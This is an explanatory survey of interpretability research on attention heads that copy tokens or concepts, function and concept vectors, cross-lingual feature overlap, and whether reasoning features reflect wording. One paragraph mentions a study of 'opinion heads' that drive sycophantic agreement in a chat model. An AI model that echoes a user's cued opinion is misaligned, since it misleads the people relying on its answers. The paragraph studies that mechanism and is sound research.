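token(h) = E[P(r₁ with the output of h inserted) − P(r₁)]

The concept score uses the token after next because both types of head could raise the probability of "card", the next token. The corrupted prompt already contains "card", so a head that carried only that token would add no information. If "inals" becomes more likely, the head's output must have contained something about the rest of the word, which later layers then used at the following position.

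A head might also copy a run of tokens whether or not they form a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured each head's effect on r₂, the second of the random tokens. Some heads raised its probability, but in all four models the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect on real names and terms. They treat this as preliminary evidence that concept heads copy meaningful units. Single heads have small effects, however. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b scores about ten times as high as the next one, yet it adds only 0.0011 to the probability of the second token. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for judging how much any one head matters.

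Ranking heads by token-copying score and by concept-copying score gives two lists with little overlap. Across all heads, the scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Attention patterns support the distinction. When a text repeats "the false azure in the windowpane", the top token heads in Llama-2-7b attend from the second "the" to "window", the next token to copy. The top concept heads attend to "ane", the last piece of the word, where models tend to gather the whole word's meaning. In this model, the token-copying score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept-copying score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the word's last token. Because these correlations are moderate and some heads attend to both places, classifying heads by attention alone would mislabel many of them.

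In these prompts, a head can locate the word just by matching the repeated random tokens. A high concept score is therefore evidence that the head's OV circuit carries more than the next token, but not that its QK circuit matches anything more abstract than words.

### Removing each type of head

To test what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, with the last entry missing. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads in one of the two rankings with those heads' average outputs on ordinary text. In Llama-2-7b, the results depended on which ranking they used.

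| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Stays accurate | Stays accurate |

The last row suggests that the two types of head work in parallel, since the model can copy a familiar word using either type. Psychologists similarly describe two routes for reading, one through spelling and another through whole words. A patient who had lost the spelling route read "canary" as "parrot".

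Llama-2-7b made comparable errors without its top 32 token heads. When asked to repeat a sentence exactly, it dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. The other three models also changed the code, but their versions were not equivalent to the original. These are individual examples. The researchers chose 32 heads because removing that many disrupted exact copying without stopping copying altogether.

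The separation is less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suggest that the two roles may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. Some of OLMo's top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which is consistent with the roles separating gradually, but this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

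If concept heads carry meanings, their output should be usable in another language. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) reports a test of this in Llama-2-7b. Researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Such transfers succeeded almost 40% of the time, close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese.

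The weights of the heads give further evidence. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the sum to the model's residual vectors for single words. They tested whether, for example, Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The token heads' matrices worked better for changes in word form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Either set worked for making nouns plural, but only the token heads worked for verbs.

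The same sum of concept-head matrices can show what the heads would copy from a given position. Feucht and colleagues apply it at the last token of "cardinals" and get words related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The word's tokens are identical in all three cases, so the heads must be copying something that comes from the context, which could be the word's sense or only the topic of the surrounding text.

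### Controls for shared words

Copying can look like translation when two languages share words. A head that copied the French word "animal" would also give the right English answer. Feucht and colleagues therefore excluded pairs that begin with the same token, and scored only the first token of each answer. This prevents a head from getting the right answer by copying the source word's first token, but it leaves pairs with similar spelling, such as "spécialités" and "specialties". *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) sorts translations more finely, by whether the model could copy all, some or none of the answer's tokens from the source word. When no tokens overlap, a correct answer can't come from copying tokens alone.

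Word length is another possible confound. The concept score selects heads by their effect on multi-token words, so removing them might hurt translation only because many of the words are long. Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7b with words of one, two and three tokens. Removing concept heads did less damage to translation for single-token French words, although the contrast with exact copying remained, and it was clearer for words of two or three tokens. Token heads may therefore help with meaning when a word is a single token, and the main experiment probably overstates the division between token heads and concept heads for short words.

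A head can also carry a meaning that the text describes but never names. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which respond to a cue in the prompt that favours a particular answer. To test whether these are just induction heads that copy the answer from the cue, the paper measured how well each head matches repeated tokens and how strongly it copies what it attends to. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed both thresholds, but none of the top ten opinion heads did. The opinion heads also carried the opinion when it shared no tokens with the answer it specified. This is stronger evidence against copying, because a head could fail the usual thresholds for induction and still copy words in particular contexts.

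When a task has few possible answers, the examples in a prompt may also contain the right one by chance. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) measured this with two models of one billion parameters. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, they ignored the training loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which lowered its accuracy at repeating random tokens by 66%. They tested both models on 34 tasks that normally require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a capital city.

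| Prompt | Usual training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example shares the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Part of the first model's accuracy on ordinary prompts evidently came from copying. Concept heads still formed in the second model, so they don't seem to need strong token copying to develop. The main comparison uses one training run per model, although there are also two supplementary runs and a larger pair of models.

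### Matching a sound and copying a line break

The concept heads of Feucht and colleagues copy something abstract but may locate it by matching words. While using HeadVis to browse induction heads on ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the opposite combination, which matches something abstract but copies a literal token. The head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which rhymes with it. A literal induction head would not be expected to attend there, because "gleam" has not appeared earlier in the text.

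QK attribution showed that the most important feature on the query side represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the most important one on the key side represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head therefore attends to what followed an earlier rhyme, just as a literal induction head attends to what followed an earlier copy of the same token. Its OV circuit also works like a literal induction head's, in that a feature for the line break at the attended position contributes to a feature that makes the model write a line break.

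The match may still depend on spelling, because "gleam" and "dream" share the letters "eam" as well as a sound. "Gleam" rhymes with "theme", which ends in different letters, while "bead" and "head" end in the same letters but don't rhyme. Testing the head on both types of pair would show whether it responds to sound or to spelling.

| Head | How it can find the position | What it copies |
|---|---|---|
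| Token induction head | A repeated token | The next token |
| Concept induction head | A repeated token | The meaning of a word |
| Rhyme-matching head | A similar sound | A line break |

Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, and the looser matching appeared in middle layers.

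A head can also copy information about sound. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a head in Llama 3.2 that attends from the end of a prompt to the word that the answer should rhyme with. Decoding the head's output produced tokens, in more than one language, that sounded roughly like that word. Both heads are phonetic, but one uses sound to determine where it attends, while the other copies sound into its output. A claim that a head is abstract or literal should therefore specify which of its two circuits it describes.

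### Function vectors and concept vectors

The heads described so far carry a word's meaning or match its sound, but others carry the task the model is performing. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model usually answers "dirty" without being told to give opposites. Earlier research found a small set of heads whose outputs add up to a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model give opposites even when the prompt has no examples. Many researchers took function vectors to represent the relation between the words, here "antonym".

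Translation shows how function-vector heads differ from the concept heads of Feucht and colleagues. When the researchers moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7b kept the meaning of the German word but answered in English. Moving the outputs of concept heads changed the meaning but kept the language. The result for function-vector heads depended on the languages, since a similar transfer from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt to a Japanese-to-Chinese one didn't make the model answer in Italian. The two sets of heads also overlap, since the top concept head in both Llama models is also the top function-vector head.

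*Translation Heads* (2026) reports a similar division in Gemma-3-12B. Removing 1% of the model's heads, chosen for their role in the output language, made it mix French with other languages. After removal of a different 1%, chosen for their role in translating content, the model still wrote French but left out parts of the meaning. Heads important for translation may also have other uses. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that removing ten of them lowered translation quality about twice as much as removing random heads and also affected tasks within a single language.

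Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors stay the same when only the format of the question changes. They used 50 prompts for each combination of seven relations (including antonym, synonym, category and cause) and three formats (examples in English, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English). They ran these 1,050 prompts on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

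They ranked every head in two ways. The first ranking measures causal effect. In a corrupted prompt such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", the examples no longer illustrate a relation. The researchers inserted a head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became:

effect(h) = E[P(right answer with the output of h inserted) − P(right answer)]

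The second ranking measures whether a head's output depends on the relation and not on the format. It uses representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience:

similarity(h) = rank correlation, over all pairs of prompts i and j, between cos(v_i, v_j) and same(i, j)

Here v_i is the head's output on prompt i, and same(i, j) is 1 if both prompts illustrate the same relation and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four prompts, with one open question and one multiple-choice question each for antonyms and categories. A head scores 1 if its outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.9 when the relation is the same and 0.1 otherwise. If the similarity instead depends in this way on whether the format is the same, the head scores −0.5, although it may still help the model answer in either format.

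Summing the outputs of the top heads in the first ranking gives a function vector, and summing those of the top heads in the second gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors from the same format type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors, so concept vectors also retain some information about format. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice questions asked for a word instead of a letter, so the difference between letter and word answers doesn't fully explain the grouping.

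The two rankings differed most at the top. In every model, they shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top 20. In Llama-3.1-8B, they shared 28 of their top 100 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

### Steering the answer for "salty"

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of English antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation in one prompt. Given the query "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. They then added an antonym vector from one of the three formats. The table shows which token's probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

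| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French examples | "su" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | "(" (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The token "su" begins *sucré*, a French word for "sweet", and the opening bracket begins a multiple-choice answer such as "(a)". The function vector therefore carried over the language or layout of its source along with the relation. This example is unusually clear. Across relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. Concept vectors from English antonyms also made the model produce Spanish antonyms in a Spanish prompt, so they don't just promote English words.

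The evidence for concept vectors is weakest for multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary version of this research, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that concept and function vectors from multiple-choice questions both had almost no effect on a similar task. They also found that concept vectors are poor at starting a task when the prompt has no examples. Llama-3.1-70B then answered correctly 58% of the time with function vectors and only 2% with concept vectors. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt.

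### Why a causal effect and independence from format need separate tests

When researchers transfer a head's output between prompts in the same format, any information about the format is correct for both, so a head that carries "antonym in a multiple-choice question" passes this test as easily as one that carries "antonym". Comparing outputs across formats would separate the two, but the comparison doesn't change anything in the model, so it can't show whether the model uses what the head carries. For example, Opiełka and colleagues found in their earlier study that concept vectors often represented the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong.

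When Opiełka and colleagues transferred head outputs between formats in Llama-3.1-70B, which might seem to test both properties at once, they again found mainly function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads. Moving a single head's output from multiple-choice to open English questions raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23 on average, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Transfers in the other direction raised it by at most 0.02, so they provide little evidence about which heads matter for multiple choice.

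One vector may therefore be able to replace another even when their cosine similarity is low. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this across eight wordings of each of 12 tasks in six models. On antonyms in Llama-3.1-8B, steering was right 74% of the time whether the vector came from the same wording or a different one. On English-to-Spanish translation, accuracy fell from 83% to 66% when the vector came from a different wording. After accounting for the task, the similarity between two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred.

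Nadaf's results are evidence that function vectors aren't tied to exact wording, but they don't contradict the findings on multiple choice. He didn't include that format, and he extracted vectors from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. His prompts also contained a keyword for the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so a vector could succeed by strengthening an instruction already in the prompt.

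Evidence also suggests that heads selected for representing a concept have a causal role. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gave 17 models sequences with abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. They removed more and more heads in order of function-vector or concept-vector score, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random heads. The extra loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for function-vector heads, with about 12% of all heads removed, and at 20.7 points for concept-vector heads, with about 20% removed. The earlier test inserted one head at a time into a prompt with no usable pattern, so it could easily have missed heads that contribute as a group or depend on information already in the prompt.

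Attention patterns were a poor guide to these effects. Many heads attended mainly to the symbol that occurred only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Removing them usually did less damage than removing the same number of random heads, even though attending to that symbol seems useful for finding the answer. Removing 130 heads that attended to the repeated symbols from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later concept heads. The removed heads evidently helped with the answer in some way other than supplying the representation of the pattern.

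A model can also perform well when these methods detect no format-independent representation. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found no heads that represented "next" or "previous" consistently across lists, letters and words. The highest similarity score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonym. Llama-3.1-70B still gave the right neighbour in familiar lists, such as days and months, 98% of the time. On puzzles that apply "next" to letters, its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet and 10% with a slightly reordered one, as might be expected if it relied on memorised sequences. But the analysis detects only similarities in direction, so the model may represent "next" in a form the analysis would miss.

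## Measuring which features two topics or two languages share

Features, like heads, can depend on format. To find features for a topic, researchers often compare the features that two sets of texts activate, and treat a large overlap as a sign that the model processes the texts similarly. But shared templates, punctuation and common words also increase the overlap.

### Two measures of overlap

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features active in both sets of texts by the number active in at least one:

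J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose texts on baking and texts on biochemistry activate 40 features each, 10 of which they share. Together they activate 70 different features, so the index is 10/70 = 0.14. Now suppose every text follows the template "Let the … before you …", and 8 of the 10 shared features respond to this template. Removing those 8 leaves 32 features per topic, 2 of them shared, and the index falls to 2/62 = 0.03.

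The Jaccard index ignores how active a feature is. Another measure averages each feature's activation over the texts on each topic, then correlates the two lists of averages, but a single strong feature can dominate the result. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features. Each topic activates ten features of its own, with an average activation of 2, and the only feature the topics share responds to full stops, with an average activation of 20. The correlation is 0.91, although the Jaccard index is only 1/21, or about 0.05. Without the full-stop feature, the correlation is about −0.01.

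Very frequent features also raise both measures, because they are active in nearly any text. The index also depends on how many features are active. For two unrelated texts, the expected index is about 0.005 if each activates a random 1% of a dictionary, and about 0.23 if each activates a random 38%. An index therefore means little unless it is compared with a floor, which is the overlap between unrelated texts measured in the same way.

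### Separating topic from form

A better design varies topic and form independently. The table gives invented examples.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same form | Two numbered recipes for bread | A numbered recipe for bread and a numbered protocol for a gel |
| Different forms | A numbered recipe for bread and a letter about baking it | A numbered recipe for bread and a letter about running a gel |

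The bottom right cell gives the baseline overlap, for different topics in different forms. If the index is 0.12 there, 0.20 for the same topic in different forms, and 0.35 for different topics in the same form, then sharing a topic adds 0.08 and sharing a form adds 0.23. A researcher who compared only the two numbered recipes would probably have attributed their overlap to the topic, when it came mostly from the layout.

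This design separates topic from layout but not from vocabulary. The recipe and the letter about bread will both mention flour and dough, so features for those words would count as features for the topic.

### Two small public tests

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares different versions of short texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. For example, one subtraction appears as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". For each version of a topic, the post identifies specialist features, which are strongly active on those texts and rarely active on other topics. Specialists for different versions of the same topic overlapped little. The mean Jaccard index was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma, and about a third of the pairs of versions shared no specialists.

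The post concludes that specialists mainly detect surface form, because these values are far below 1. But it doesn't give the overlap expected by chance. Two lists of five features chosen at random from GPT-2's 24,576 would almost never overlap, so 0.151 may also be evidence that some specialists do follow the topic. Most forms also occur in only one topic (only Python has pseudocode, and only mathematics has symbolic notation), so there are few examples of different topics in the same form.

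When the post compared all active features instead of only specialists, texts grouped by topic. In GPT-2 Small, cosine similarity was about 0.5 for texts on the same topic and 0.14 for texts on different topics. This is weak evidence for shared meaning, because many of the same-topic texts share most of their words, as in "I'm planning a trip to Japan" and "He's planning a trip to Japan".

Another forum experiment tested whether abstract and concrete words activate different features in Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model. A low index here means the two groups are well separated. The original prompts used one template for abstract words ("A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is") and another for concrete ones ("One of the components of limestone is"), and gave an index of 0.059. When both groups used the same neutral template, the index rose to between 0.17 and 0.24, which shows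 that templates can reduce overlap as well as inflate it.

The distinction between abstract and concrete words remained when the prompt was only the word itself, with an index of 0.154. But the features behind it were not reliably the same, since a feature's preference for abstract or concrete words in this test correlated only weakly with its preference in full sentences (r = 0.211). Even some features that were stable across templates reflected accidents of the word list, such as one that responded to the letter "m", which several of the concrete words contain. The experiment used only ten words of each type and changed nothing inside the model, so it can't show that any of these features represents abstractness.

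### Translation as a control

Translation is a stronger control than rewording because it changes nearly all the words while keeping the meaning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from the Transformer Circuits Thread, compares paragraphs on many topics with their translations between English, French and Chinese. For each layer, the researchers recorded which features were active anywhere in each version and measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features were highly language-specific in the first and last layers and more widely shared in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a higher proportion of features between languages than a smaller model did, especially when the languages had different alphabets.

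The researchers also traced how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in the three languages. Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned attribution graphs, so some features that were active in every language had little influence in at least one.

Interventions supported the idea of a shared core. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question. When they replaced features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The synonym features had to be set to six times their activity on the original prompt, so this is a less direct test of how the model normally works. English also had a special role, since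 the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, such as number in Turkish, they trained a classifier to read the property from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B or Aya-23-8B. They estimated which SAE features influenced each classifier most and compared the top 32 between languages. Languages shared up to half of these features for the same property. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

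For comparison, the multilingual features for different grammatical values, such as masculine gender and past tense, overlapped by 13.9% on average. Masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6%, probably because many languages mark gender and number together, as French does in *il* ("he"). So even a 40% overlap can arise because two properties tend to occur together.

Removing all features that were influential in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%. To test whether the model itself uses such features, Brinkmann and colleagues changed single features while it translated. This often changed the intended property, such as tense or number, and rarely affected others. But some features that strongly influenced a classifier did not have a similar influence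 on the translation.

The autoencoders may also make sharing look more common than it is. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them mainly on English, so the autoencoders may have missed features specific to other languages. But other methods give similar results. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*) found a direction in Gemma 2B that represents whether a subject is singular or plural. English and Spanish share this direction, and it affects the model's predictions. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages.

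### Features for a single language

Models also have features for particular languages. To find them, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how often each feature was active in 15 languages. They rescaled these frequencies to add up to one and calculated their entropy:

H = −(sum over languages k of p_k ln p_k)

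Here p_k is the rescaled frequency for language k. A feature active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and a feature equally active in all 15 has an entropy of ln 15, or about 2.7.

Andrylie and colleagues also required a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language. They found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages.

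Some features are active in nearly every text in a particular language, so any two French texts will share the French ones whatever their topic. Discarding all very frequent features would remove this overlap, but it would also hide how the model represents languages.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian allows an unusually clean comparison because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Conversion keeps every word but changes how the model splits the text into tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the features active at the last token of 30 sentences, averaging over five Gemma 3 models.

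| Pair of sentences | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in both scripts | 0.58 |
| A Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the other script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

The last two rows show that the choice of floor matters. Comparing 0.58 with the Serbian–English value would attribute to the sentence's meaning some overlap that any two Serbian sentences have. Between the smallest and largest models, the index for the same sentence rose only from 0.50 to 0.65, but the floor for unrelated Serbian sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The margin therefore grew from 0.08 to 0.44, a much larger increase than in the raw index.

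In a larger follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) changed script, wording and language separately in 300 sentences. In Gemma 3 27B, the average index was 0.73 after a change of script, 0.63 after rewording in English, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. The index was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which differ in all three respects, and 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. If each sentence activates 15 features, an index of 0.39 means about eight shared features, and 0.13 means three or four.

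Individual features can be unreliable even when two sets overlap substantially. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content. In a late layer, these features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases but on 30.1% of Serbian versions. They were inactive on more sentences in Cyrillic (34.6%) than in Latin script (25.6%), even though the words were the same. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on a sentence about a Polish skier only when it was in Serbian Cyrillic. The comparison favours English and Russian because the features were selected for being active in those languages, but this can't explain the difference between the Serbian scripts. Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms that are rarer in the training data. A more general feature may also have been active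 instead, so the model did not necessarily lose the content.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports much less sharing between scripts. In Llama-3.2-1B, text in a language's native script and the same text in Latin letters activated largely separate features at every layer. But the analysis covered features associated with particular languages, and those features may be especially sensitive to script. Karne adds that models rarely see romanised text in most such languages, whereas Serbian speakers use both scripts. Both papers seem to show that script matters in later layers, and *The Latin Substrate* (2026) also found that native and romanised versions become easier to separate in deeper layers.

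### What translation leaves uncontrolled

Translation leaves some words almost unchanged, including names, numbers, borrowed words and cognates (words with a common origin, such as English "music" and French *musique*). Comparing unrelated texts does not correct for this, because both versions of a report about a skier contain the skier's name, but an unrelated report does not. Feature overlap caused by the name therefore looks like overlap caused by the topic.

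Shared spelling can also affect a model when the meanings differ. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) studied how Dutch–English models handle false friends, such as "slim", which means "clever" in Dutch. When the two languages shared tokens for these words, the models predicted them more easily than words found in only one language.

Features that depend on shared tokens during training may still represent meaning. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained bilingual models with different amounts of shared vocabulary. Models with any overlap, even between words with different meanings, represented relationships in meaning across languages much better than models with none. A test of shared features therefore needs to control for tokens that appear in both of the texts being compared, but not for tokens the two languages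 share elsewhere. Researchers can do this by excluding matching words, as Feucht and colleagues did in their translation tests, and by replacing names and numbers in one of the texts.

Choosing languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese, removes most shared spelling but not shared layout. A numbered recipe keeps its numbering in Chinese, so the unrelated texts used to measure baseline feature overlap should also be numbered lists.

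Translation also keeps the meaning of a stock phrase. If feature F is active at "before" in the dough sentence and at the corresponding word in Chinese, F does not depend on the English words "for an hour before". But it may respond to any mention of an hour passing before an event, whether or not the wait was required, including the one in the sentence about the empty shop.

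## Testing whether a feature follows the words or the concept

Translation alone can't settle what feature F detects. A more direct test is to write some texts that contain the words without the concept and others that contain the concept without the words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues try both on features that seem to represent reasoning. They pick features that are more active on reasoning than on other text, then insert the words that activate each feature most into unrelated passages. For features that these words don't activate, they have a language model write counterexamples and paraphrases.

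### Choosing the candidates

The reasoning texts come from two collections. One, s1K-1.1, contains worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the other, General Inquiry, contains step-by-step answers to questions on many subjects. The comparison texts come from the Pile, a large collection of general writing. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

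d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the activations vary within each group. If a feature averages 5 on reasoning text and 3 on other text, and s is 2.5, then d is 0.8. If the activations in each group follow a bell curve, a random reasoning passage would activate the feature more than a random passage of other text about 71% of the time.

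For each configuration, a combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, the candidates were the 100 features with the highest d. The main experiments covered 14 configurations in two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which conventionally counts as a medium to large difference. But the two groups overlap considerably, so these features are far from clean detectors of reasoning even before they are tested for wording. When the researchers ranked features in one configuration by how well they separated pairs of passages, the top 100 scored the reasoning passage higher only 67% of the time on average.

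The contrast also can't separate reasoning from its usual style, since words such as "So", "Let" and "Wait" are more common in worked solutions. In the Gemma 3 models, the candidate lists from the two collections shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features, as we would expect if many candidates followed the style of one collection.

### Inserting the words that activate a feature

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues ranked single tokens, pairs and triples by how strongly they activated it in reasoning text. They inserted some of these into 500 passages from the Pile and compared the feature's activations with those on 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight insertion methods. Some put three of the top ten tokens (less than 5% of a 64-token passage) at the start, scattered them through the passage or replaced random words with them. Others inserted pairs or triples, or kept tokens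 together with the words that usually precede them.

The researchers again measured the difference with Cohen's d and classified each feature by the largest of its eight effects. The shares in the table combine the published counts for the 14 main configurations.

| Class | Largest effect of insertion | Average share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 44% | 23–66% |
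| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% | 10–55% |

In each main configuration, 45–90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. Adding eight configurations with other models or other ways of ranking features widened the range to 43–96%.

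These totals include some small effects. At a d of 0.2, a passage with the inserted words activates the feature more than one without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words made no difference. The share with large effects varies greatly between models, and was at most 8% in two Gemma 2 models.

In one configuration, the paper also compares activation sizes. The mean was 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and the paper concludes that insertion raises activations to the level of real reasoning. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the inserted words reproduced the highest activations much better than the typical ones.

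### Would a true concept feature pass?

A feature that represents a concept should normally respond to words for it. For example, a feature for dogs might be active on "dog", "puppy" and "it barked at the postman". Inserting "dog" into a passage about tax law would activate it, so the procedure would class it as token-driven. The insertion test shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature needs them. The study ran the paraphrase test only on context-dependent features, so it doesn't show whether the other 74% also respond to reasoning in different words.

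A positive control, in which features already known to represent a concept go through the same procedure, would show how often the procedure rejects such features. The paper has no such control. It also has no random-word control, since all eight methods insert the feature's own top words, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the passage. In one configuration, putting the tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of the features, and any three unconnected words would make a strange opening. To check this for feature F, a researcher could insert "for an hour before" into some passages and an equally common phrase, such as "at the end of", into others.

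Classing features by their largest effect also puts a feature that responds to only one method in the same class as a feature that responds to all eight. Random noise is probably a smaller problem. With 500 passages in each group, d has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance would rarely produce an effect of 0.2 even in eight attempts.

The paper's other measure of word dependence, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its 30 most activating tokens, also gives different results. For all three models and every layer studied, more features got over half their activation from these tokens on General Inquiry than on s1K. Yet in five of the seven comparisons, fewer General Inquiry candidates than s1K candidates were sensitive to insertion. This may be because General Inquiry repeats stock phrases such as "First, I need to", which would concentrate a feature's activation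 on a few tokens whatever the feature represents.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

In the next stage, Gemini 3 Pro uses a context-dependent feature's top words and most activating passages to propose a pattern the feature might detect. In each round, it writes five passages that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that keep the reasoning but avoid the pattern. Each new passage then goes through the model under study.

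A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if the feature activates on it at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum. The process stops after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classifies the feature as representing reasoning or not.

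Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the 364 context-dependent features in the main configurations. Gemini classified none of them as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236. None of 117 features from three other models were classified as genuine reasoning features either.

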